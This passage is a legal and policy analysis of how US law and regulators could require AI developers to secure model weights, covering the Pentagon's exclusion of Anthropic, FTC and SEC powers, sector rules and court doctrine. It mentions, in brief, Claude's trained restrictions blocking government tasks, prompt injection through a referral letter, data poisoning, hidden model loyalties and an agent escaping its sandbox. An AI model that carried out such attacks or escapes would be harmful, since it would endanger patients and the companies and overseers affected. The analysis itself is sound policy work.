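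In early June 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* says the memorandum replaces a Biden administration one that encouraged dependence on single vendors. Agencies are to adopt advanced models from several companies and ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that troops depend on.

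The memorandum requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026). It also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Both provisions are addressed to agencies, which would have to use contract terms to bind a developer.

The rule against unapproved changes protects the Pentagon from a supplier that withdraws a feature during an operation. It could also delay security fixes, because a developer that discovered a serious jailbreak could repair its commercial model at once but would need approval to change the military's copy. A contract could avoid this delay by approving certain urgent fixes in advance.

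The memorandum may do more to protect model weights through the help it offers companies. It promises high-security computing facilities for future AI systems and partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These could help a developer reach security levels that it could not reach alone, but companies can refuse the help.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

Federal agencies can suspend or debar a bad contractor, which keeps it out of new contracts across the government. Those procedures normally give the company a chance to defend itself. Two newer statutes let officials exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk" with fewer protections, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in 2026.

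When Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, he also threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk. His deadline was 5:00 p.m. on February 27. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal supply chain risk determination on March 3.

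| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 measure for the Pentagon | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| The risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
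| Other safeguards | Consultation with officials, an internal risk assessment and an explanation to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which an urgent security interest can delay |
| Court | Ordinary federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from all business with a supplier. The government conceded in court that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis. The Justice Department also said that the section 3252 designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports. A contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, because Anthropic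 would not be a formal subcontractor. The Pentagon could ban that use only under a different power.

### The two court rulings

Anthropic had to bring two cases because section 4713 sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. The company challenged the other actions before Judge Rita Lin in California.

Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She read the statute as concerned with covert acts or hacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with the company. Pentagon regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence instead. The Pentagon also did not explain, in its records or its letters to Congress, which less intrusive measures it had considered.

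The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before use. The government did not rebut that evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. Judge Lin noted that many other software suppliers could do the same.

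She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The government's later actions support her doubts about the security explanation. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By April, according to news reports the judge cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The agency is part of the department that had called Anthropic a risk.

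The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite result on section 4713. A 2–1 majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude might not perform as needed. It pointed to restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had added to the uncertainty. The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, holding that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

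Some of this difference comes from the statutes. Section 4713, the newer one, says "any person" where section 3252 says "an adversary", so it more easily covers an American company with no hostile ties. The harder issue is whether a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling, so it looked at what Anthropic did, not why. The definition gives that reading some support because Congress put "maliciously" beside only one item.

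Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to stop deceptive acts of subversion. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Her reading fits the word "sabotage" and the statute's general purpose better. It also leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying a product whose terms it dislikes, which Judge Lin said it could do anyway.

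CCIA has an interest in the outcome because technology companies want to set terms when they sell to the government, but its concern about leverage is reasonable. Before the decision, TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that the government could not lawfully use security findings as a pretext in disputes over commercial terms. If the decision stands, a supplier negotiating with the Pentagon has to consider exclusion as well as the loss of one contract.

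As of late November 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under section 4713, but Judge Lin's ruling blocked the broader measures. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the exclusion in April. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. That prediction is uncertain because three reversals don't show how often the full court leaves such rulings in place.

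### Exclusion for poor security

The Anthropic dispute was about limits on use, but an agency could also try to exclude a developer for protecting its models poorly. Section 4713 would suit that case better in one respect. "Any person" includes a foreign hacker, so an agency could argue that weak security would let the hacker plant a hidden function in a model before the government installed it. This is close to the kind of sabotage Judge Henderson thought Congress had in mind, and the agency would not need to show that the developer had bad motives.

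The statute fits theft of the weights less well, because it concerns attacks that spy on, disrupt or manipulate a government product or its information. If a thief copies a developer's weights and runs them elsewhere, the government's copy keeps working. The agency would have to argue that the thief might use the stolen copy to find ways to attack the government's version.

Before excluding the developer, the agency would also have to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. A contract clause requiring better security is an obvious alternative. Exclusion therefore makes most sense when a developer refuses such a clause or repeatedly violates it.

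### What a clause does to two developers

Suppose the Pentagon's contracts require AI suppliers to meet RAND's SL3, the security level meant to stop crime syndicates and industrial spies, for every copy of the weights of the models it buys. The requirement would not bind the example developer, which has no government contract.

The clause might still reach that developer through another company. If a defense contractor built a military planning tool on the developer's model and made the developer a subcontractor, the contractor would ask it to accept SL3. If the developer refused, the contractor would have to find another model or lose the work. But if the contractor's staff only used the public chatbot to write code, the Justice Department's position in the Anthropic case suggests the developer would not be a subcontractor. An off-the-shelf exception could weaken the clause further.

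Suppose a developer earns a large share of its income from federal sales, and those sales bring in $300 million a year in profit. It will probably improve its security if SL3 costs $100 million a year, but will probably leave the federal market if SL3 costs $500 million. The clause is therefore most likely to improve security at a company for which government work is valuable and which is already close to SL3. A developer with very poor security may have to spend much more to reach it.

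The developer could also reduce its costs by selling the government a separate model. Anthropic already had dedicated "Claude Gov" models for national security users. A clause covering only the weights of the model sold would then protect that model but not a more capable commercial one. The Pentagon could prevent this by making the whole company's security a condition of sale, though a clause that broad would be less closely related to the purchase.

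Anthropic may face more commercial pressure from the loss of other customers than from the loss of its Pentagon contract. Its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", partly because defense contractors and related customers might leave. The government did not rebut that estimate, which covered all the challenged measures, including Hegseth's unlawful ban on commercial activity. A lawful exclusion would probably cost Anthropic less, since contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

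Federal contracts can also give a developer security help that it would otherwise lack. Under a classified contract, the government can clear the developer's employees, which provides the staff vetting that the SL5 draft calls for, and may share intelligence about threats. For a company that already wants strong security, this help may be a better reason to accept the clause than the revenue.

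## Consumer, investor and industry regulators

Contract clauses bind only companies that want the government's business, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against almost any company that sells to the public, including the example developer. It has brought cases over poor data security for more than 20 years. However, it must show that the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly, and Congress wrote those tests long before the security of model weights became a concern.

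### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Bullock and colleagues set out the tests for unfairness and deception.

A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

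A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Unfairness can apply to a company that has promised nothing, but the FTC has to identify an injury.

The leading case on whether poor security is an unfair practice involved the hotel group Wyndham. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into its systems three times and took payment card details of more than 619,000 guests, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text and use easily guessed passwords. Wyndham replied that the FTC's power over unfair practices did not cover cybersecurity, and that the FTC had never told companies what standard to meet.

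In 2015, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected both arguments. It held that the statute gave Wyndham fair notice, because any company could see that it had to weigh the probability and size of the harm to consumers against the cost of better security. Wyndham's claim that it lacked notice was especially weak after the second break-in. Companies therefore have a duty to take reasonable security measures, and the FTC enforces that duty one company at a time.

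The Eleventh Circuit limited that duty in 2018. An employee of LabMD, a small medical testing company, had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file with personal information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court assumed that careless security could be unfair, but it threw out the order because it did not specify what LabMD had to do, so a judge could not determine whether the company had complied.

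The FTC has since written more specific orders. An order requiring an AI developer to "reasonably protect" its model weights could fail for the same reason as the LabMD order. It would be much easier to enforce an order requiring multifactor authentication on every account that can read the weights. The FTC could take the detailed requirements from RAND's security levels.

These two rulings matter a lot because there are few others. The FTC told Congress in February 2026 that it had brought more than 90 data security actions, according to Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026). Bullock and colleagues found that the vast majority of such cases settled, with the companies agreeing to particular security practices and outside audits.

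### The FTC and AI since 2025

Andrew Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman in January 2025, has moved the FTC away from untested readings of section 5, according to Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*. In December 2025, the commission voted 2–0 to cancel a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. It held that an AI tool's potential for misuse was not enough to make its developer liable, as Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) explains. The commissioners would have the same objection to bringing a case against a developer merely because criminals might jailbreak its model.

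The FTC continued to bring ordinary security cases. That same month, it announced ten-year orders against two companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders*. One was Illuminate Education, where hackers had accessed the data of more than 10 million students using the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier.

The other company, Illusory Systems, ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks and described itself as "security-first". In June 2022, it released inadequately tested code with a serious flaw, and hackers exploited it that August to take about $186 million, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Announces Settlement With Crypto Firm Over Exploited Security Vulnerability* (2026). The FTC alleged deception and unfairness. This case is the more useful precedent for AI developers because the complaint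 concerned how a company built and tested its software, not how it stored personal data. An FTC official announcing the settlement said that the Act "requires companies to take reasonable security measures".

By September 2026, the FTC was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an official confirmed in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). METR is an unusual target, since section 5 generally applies only to for-profit organisations. On October 14, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. They cover security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With these documents, the FTC can compare what the companies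 did with what they told customers, which is how it would build a deception case. On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Ferguson has said that a company is responsible for what its AI agents do, and that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that this creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need detailed logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. Companies would be sensible to keep such logs, but a chairman's remark at a conference is not legally binding. After *LabMD*, the FTC would have to write a logging requirement into an order before it could punish a company for ignoring it.

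The commission has also proposed a policy statement on AI systems that steer their answers towards undisclosed aims. The statement would treat such steering as potentially deceptive when the company markets the system as accurate, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (2026). The same reasoning could apply if someone planted a hidden loyalty in a model and the developer kept marketing the model as trustworthy. However, the proposal was not aimed at tampering and would not tell developers how to prevent it.

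### A broken promise about model weights

Suppose the example developer writes on its website, "We keep our model weights on isolated servers that only vetted staff can access." In fact, an engineering team keeps a second copy in ordinary cloud storage, and a thief downloads it using only a contractor's stolen password.

The FTC could easily show that the statement was false, and it would not need to prove that the developer knew about the second copy. The developer's best defence would be that the statement was not material. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, but a company can try to rebut that. The weights of a general-purpose chatbot don't normally hold its customers' files, so a person paying $20 a month for help with emails may not care where the weights are kept. The FTC's case would be stronger if the developer had made the claim when selling to businesses, particularly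 those that had paid for a version trained on their own confidential records. Someone with the weights of such a model might be able to extract some of those records.

An unfairness claim would be harder. The theft injures the developer first, and then perhaps strangers whom the thief attacks with the model. Those strangers need not be the developer's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the Ninth Circuit upheld an unfairness judgment against a website that let fraudsters create checks drawn on other people's bank accounts. But in that case the FTC had a long record of actual fraud. If nobody had yet used the stolen weights to hurt anyone, the FTC would have to show that such injury was likely, and it recently decided in Rytr's case that potential misuse was not enough.

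If the FTC won or settled, its order could go beyond correcting the website to cover other conduct related to the violation. It might require the developer to find every copy of its weights, restrict access to each, and pay for regular outside assessments over ten or twenty years. Such an order would impose a true security requirement even on a developer that sells nothing to the government. Each violation of the order could cost the developer more than $50,000.

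A company would pay much less for a first violation, because the FTC generally can't fine it for breaking section 5 itself. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC can't use one of its main routes to court to get refunds for consumers.

The developer could have avoided the deception claim by promising nothing. Companies that publish specific security commitments therefore take on more legal risk than companies that publish none, even though they may well be more secure. Public commitments such as the White House Accord have the same problem. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce them. This is right if a company breaks a commitment that mattered to consumers, but the FTC could not use the accord against a developer that never signed it.

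### Disclosure to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also regulates developers whose shares trade publicly. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have been public companies for years, and Anthropic went public in November 2026.

Under a 2023 rule, a public company has four business days to disclose the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a material cybersecurity incident in a public filing. The deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident, but the company may not unreasonably delay that decision. An AI developer covered by the rule could omit technical details that would impede its response, and the Attorney General could postpone the filing if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

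An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The theft of a flagship model's weights would probably qualify, since a competitor could then run the model without paying to train it. The theft of an older model's weights might not, even if the model could still help criminals, because the test concerns the value of the investment, not danger to the public.

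The rule fits containment failures less well. It defines an incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's information systems that puts those systems, or the information on them, at risk. If an AI agent leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's systems, most of the damage is to those systems rather than the developer's. Other rules might still require the developer to tell investors about the resulting lawsuits or lost customers.

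Public companies must also explain every year how they manage cyber risks, which managers are responsible and how the board oversees those risks. The rule requires a company to describe its processes, "if any", so a company with none can comply by saying so. Separately, companies must warn investors about the main risks to their business, which for an AI developer could include the theft of its best model.

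In 2023, the SEC tried to use an accounting law to penalise weak cybersecurity directly. It sued SolarWinds after Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software, which many federal agencies used. The SEC argued, among other claims, that the law's requirement for public companies to keep adequate "internal accounting controls" covered cybersecurity. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in July 2024 because the law concerns financial accounting, but he let the SEC pursue a fraud claim over a statement about security on SolarWinds' website. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025.

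The remaining threat is liability for false statements, which can be large. Investors who bought shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the offering documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. A developer that exaggerated its security before going public could owe its shareholders far more than the FTC could collect. The developer could remove that risk by improving its security or by describing it honestly, and describing it honestly usually costs less.

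### Industries that already have a security regulator

Congress has given some regulators the power to require companies to protect their systems before anything goes wrong, regardless of what the companies have promised. This authority mostly depends on the service an organisation provides, so it applies more readily to a hospital supplier or pipeline operator that deploys a model than to the model's developer.

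| Rules | Whom they bind | Main demands | Do they cover an AI component? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the food and drug act | Makers of connected medical devices | Secure design, security fixes and a list of software components | Yes, as part of the device or a related system | No permission to sell; seizure, court orders or prosecution |
| Safeguards Rule | Financial firms other than banks | Access limits, encryption, testing and supervision of suppliers | Yes, if it holds customer information or connects to a system that does | FTC order, with fines for breaking it |
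| Bulk power reliability standards | Registered owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid | Controls that depend on a system's importance | Yes, if its failure or misuse could quickly affect the grid | More than $1 million per violation per day |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) directives | Pipeline, rail and aviation operators that TSA selects | Separated networks, access limits, monitoring and fixes | Yes, if an attack on it could disrupt operations | Civil fines |

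The FTC's Safeguards Rule, issued under a 1999 banking law, applies to businesses such as mortgage lenders, tax preparers and many car dealers. A mortgage lender that connects a chatbot to its loan files must encrypt those files, require multifactor authentication for access and regularly test its defences. It must also choose suppliers that can protect customer information, require them by contract to do so and check on them periodically. The AI developer may therefore have to answer the lender's security questions, but only about the service that handles loan files. The rule does not cover the model's weights unless they contain customer information, for example because someone trained the model on loan records.

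Bank regulators may be able to go further up the supply chain. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can regulate and examine certain services that a supplier performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. The Act lists bookkeeping, statement preparation and similar clerical work. A model that processes a bank's transactions might therefore qualify, though a chatbot that drafts marketing copy probably would not. If the model did qualify, examiners could go directly to its developer. Even then, they would have power only over the service for the bank, and not over a copy of the weights in the developer's research laboratory.

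The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes security standards for the electricity sector, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them mandatory. The strictest controls apply to equipment that could harm the grid within 15 minutes if it failed or someone misused it. An AI system that tells power plants when to raise their output could easily meet that test, but one that forecasts next month's demand probably would not.

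Utilities must also manage the security risks from their suppliers. When FERC ordered a standard on this in 2016, it said the standard should not directly bind suppliers, because FERC's authority covers only the grid's owners, operators and users. A utility can demand better security from an AI developer in a contract, but FERC can't penalise the developer for refusing. A data centre that only buys electricity is ordinarily outside the security standards too, however much it uses. If regulators brought very large data centres under the reliability rules, they would do so to keep the grid stable, which has little to do with preventing the theft of files from those data centres.

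TSA's pipeline directives show how quickly a regulator can impose security rules when Congress has already given it the power. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. Later that month, TSA ordered operators of important pipelines to report cyber incidents, and in July it ordered them to take specific protective measures. TSA's statute lets it issue such directives without notice and comment when it needs to act immediately, though a board of senior officials must approve any directive lasting more than 90 days.

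The speed led to complaints from operators that some of the measures did not suit the equipment that runs pipelines, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the directive to specify the results operators must achieve. For instance, an operator now has to keep an attack on its office network from spreading to the pipeline's controls, but can propose how to do it. An AI model that adjusts pressure in the pipeline would fall under the directive because an attack on it could stop the flow of fuel. An AI assistant that summarises office email might not, unless it could reach the controls.

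### An AI medical device, step by step

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the clearest power to keep an insecure product off the market. For example, a company might sell software for reading brain scans. Its own image model looks for bleeding and alerts a specialist. The company also rents access over the internet to the example developer's frontier model, which summarizes the scan and the patient's notes.

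The software is a medical device because it is intended to help diagnose patients. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images. The device is also a "cyber device" under section 524B, which Congress added in 2022, because it contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

Before selling the device, the maker must send the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of its software components, including commercial and open-source ones. The maker must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure. Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to refuse an application that lacks this information without reviewing the rest.

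The AI components create some unusual risks. An attacker might slip altered scans into the training data so that the image model misses certain bleeds. Someone could also hide an instruction in a referral letter to make the frontier model omit the bleeding from its summary. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning and inputs designed to fool a model among the threats that makers should consider. The maker might check where its training scans came from and have the software display the image model's finding separately, so that the summary can't overwrite it.

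Suppose a researcher discovers after launch that a particular phrase in a referral letter reliably corrupts the summaries. Section 524B requires the maker to fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible if they could cause uncontrolled risks. The FDA usually doesn't need to review a change that only strengthens security, so the maker could quickly add a filter that removes the phrase. Retraining the image model would be slower, because the new version might also read scans differently. If that difference could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker would need new FDA permission, unless the agency had already approved a plan for that kind of update.

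The frontier developer's position is less clear. Its servers answer the device's requests, so they are arguably a related system, and the device maker would want evidence that they are secure. The maker might also insist on a fixed model version and quick notice of any break-in. But the FDA's quality rules generally don't apply to companies that only supply components. If the developer refused the maker's terms, the maker would have to use another model or drop the summaries, and the FDA would have no obvious way to make the developer cooperate.

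If a thief copied the frontier model's weights and used them to find phrases that corrupt the summaries, the device maker might need to do more testing. But that would be a weak basis for the FDA to dictate how the developer secures every copy of a model it built for other purposes. The developer's own chatbot would probably also fall outside section 524B, even if people asked it about their headaches, as long as the developer did not offer it as a diagnostic tool.

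### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could apply to AI developers more directly than the industry rules. It requires covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. They must report ransom payments within 24 hours.

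The reporting duties don't apply yet, because Congress left CISA to decide who and what they cover. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

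CIRCIA applies to organisations in 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, including information technology but not AI. The 2024 proposal would cover any organisation in these sectors that exceeds the federal size limit for a small business. That would probably include large AI developers and large companies that rent out computing power from their data centres. It is less clear whether it would include a property company that only leases a building and its electricity supply to a data centre operator. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) warns that the final rule could materially change which organisations are covered.

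The rule would cover smaller organisations only if they met more specific criteria. In information technology, these include selling technology to the federal government and making certain critical software, such as programs that control access to a network. If CISA dropped the size test, the rule might not cover the example developer, because it has no government customers and a chatbot is not obviously critical software. Many commenters asked CISA for a narrower scope. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the draft final rule was not public in early October, so nobody outside the government could tell then whether CISA had narrowed it.

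Under the proposal, a covered developer would probably have to report the theft of its weights as a substantial loss of confidentiality, but not a failed attempt. If an AI agent escaped and broke into another company, the victim might have to report the break-in while the developer did not, because the definition is based on damage to the reporting organisation's own systems. Trump's AI task force tried to cover such cases in October 2026 by announcing that AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and fix them, Curi reported, but the announcement is not a substitute for a statute or rule.

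CISA will have limited enforcement powers. If it suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information, then issue a subpoena, and finally refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can go to court. Congress also generally barred regulators from using a company's CIRCIA report as the basis for an enforcement action against it, which should encourage companies to report honestly and quickly. If a developer reported stolen weights, CISA could warn other companies about the thief's method, but it could not make the developer improve its security.

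## How courts limit the use of older statutes

An administration can issue a security requirement under an older statute without waiting for Congress to pass one, but someone may sue to block it. Suppose the Commerce Department cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and orders every frontier developer to protect its model weights at RAND's SL3 within a year. A developer could argue that the statute gives Commerce no such power, that the order restricts speech, or that the department skipped required procedures. Recent Supreme Court rulings make it easier to show that an agency lacks a power. But Congress has barred most of the ordinary ways to challenge export decisions.

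### Loper Bright and the end of deference

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal fisheries agency had required herring fishermen to pay for the observers it placed on their boats. The statute let the agency require observers but did not clearly settle who paid, and the lower courts had deferred to the agency.

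The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Judges can still consider an agency's view, and should give it more weight if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept it since. If Commerce claimed that using a chatbot over the internet is an export, its view would get less weight because its cloud-computing opinions from 2009 to 2014 suggested the opposite.

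*Loper Bright* still leaves agencies some discretion where Congress grants it with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within it. The Defense Production Act has many such words. Even without deferring to anyone, a judge could conclude that the Act's allocations power leaves the choice of conditions to the President. The pending bill to delete "or appropriate" from the Act's main powers would therefore matter more now than before 2024.

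### The major questions doctrine

Courts are more sceptical when an agency claims a very large power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a 2015 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants. The EPA had previously set limits that a plant could meet by running more cleanly. The new limits were so strict that utilities would have had to move production from coal to gas, wind and solar. The EPA relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction".

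The Court accepted that "system" could be read that broadly, but ruled against the EPA because a power of such economic and political significance needs clear authorisation from Congress. It gave weight to the fact that the EPA had discovered a new power in a little-used provision, that Congress had repeatedly refused to pass a similar programme, and that the agency lacked expertise in managing the electricity grid. Commerce would have a stronger claim to expertise, since its own standards institute writes security controls and tests AI models.

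The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA, the emergency economic powers law, relying on the power it gives the president to "regulate" importation. The Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains that the six Justices disagreed about the reasoning. All six accepted an argument from ordinary language, that many statutes let officials "regulate" something but the government could not name one in which that included the power to tax. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine. They noted that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in its half century, and that the government itself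 estimated the stakes in the trillions of dollars.

The ordinary-language argument would not defeat a security order, because telling a company how to store its property is regulation in the usual sense and raises no revenue. IEEPA covers the "holding" and "use" of property, which describes the storage of weights better than anything in export law. But IEEPA's requirement of a foreign interest would be an obstacle, because even a foreign shareholder in a developer might not have a legal interest in its weights.

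The government had also asked for exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both, but only two other Justices joined that part of his opinion. He also tied his reasoning on foreign affairs closely to tariffs, a power the Constitution gives to Congress alone. Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, favoured a foreign affairs exception. A government lawyer defending an export rule would use these points.

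The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine looks weaker after the ruling. According to Venable (2026), it is also still unclear whether the doctrine requires a clear statement from Congress or is one of several aids to interpretation. A developer would therefore be wise to argue first that the statute's ordinary meaning doesn't cover the order, since that argument won six votes, and to use the major questions doctrine as support.

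Legion LegalTech has already invoked the doctrine against the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models, according to War on the Rocks. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law, and novelty counts against the government under the doctrine. But the size of the claimed power also matters, and the order covered only two models from one company. An order to every frontier developer would claim more power.

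### Code, weights and outputs as speech

Even a clear statute cannot authorise an order that violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts first ask whether the Amendment covers the activity, and then whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

The leading cases on software arose from encryption rules in the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish many encryption programs online because publication would make them available abroad. Two professors sued, and their cases concerned source code, which people can read, rather than compiled object code.

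In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for a professor who wanted to publish an encryption program. The panel found that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas precisely and to check each other's work. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), holding that the First Amendment protects source code generally. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. A court would then consider what the code does when deciding whether the regulation was justified. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back for intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden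 much more speech than necessary.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit treated both source code and object code as speech between programmers, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted what the program made a computer do. A developer can therefore challenge a restriction on code under the First Amendment, but the challenge may still fail.

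On one view, model weights only instruct a machine, so they resemble an engine more than an essay. A training process sets the weights, and nobody writes them line by line. Even experts can't read them as they would read source code. A computer multiplies them by other numbers to produce an answer.

The best recent support for that view is a February 2026 Third Circuit decision in a dispute over files for 3D-printing guns. In an opinion reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. It reasoned that kicking someone in the shins communicates an idea, but the First Amendment gives nobody a right to do it. The court told judges to consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates.

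Weights on a developer's private servers would probably fail that test, because the developer is not sending them to anyone and only its own hardware processes them. A developer that publishes its weights has a better case, because researchers study published weights to learn how models represent ideas, and the developer may want to share what it has learned about training. *Corley* also supports this developer's case, since the Second Circuit did not limit protection to code that people can easily read.

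The law could soon change, because Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's ruling. It argues that the Third Circuit considered function too early and that the ruling conflicts with *Junger*. In September, the Supreme Court told New Jersey's attorney general to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

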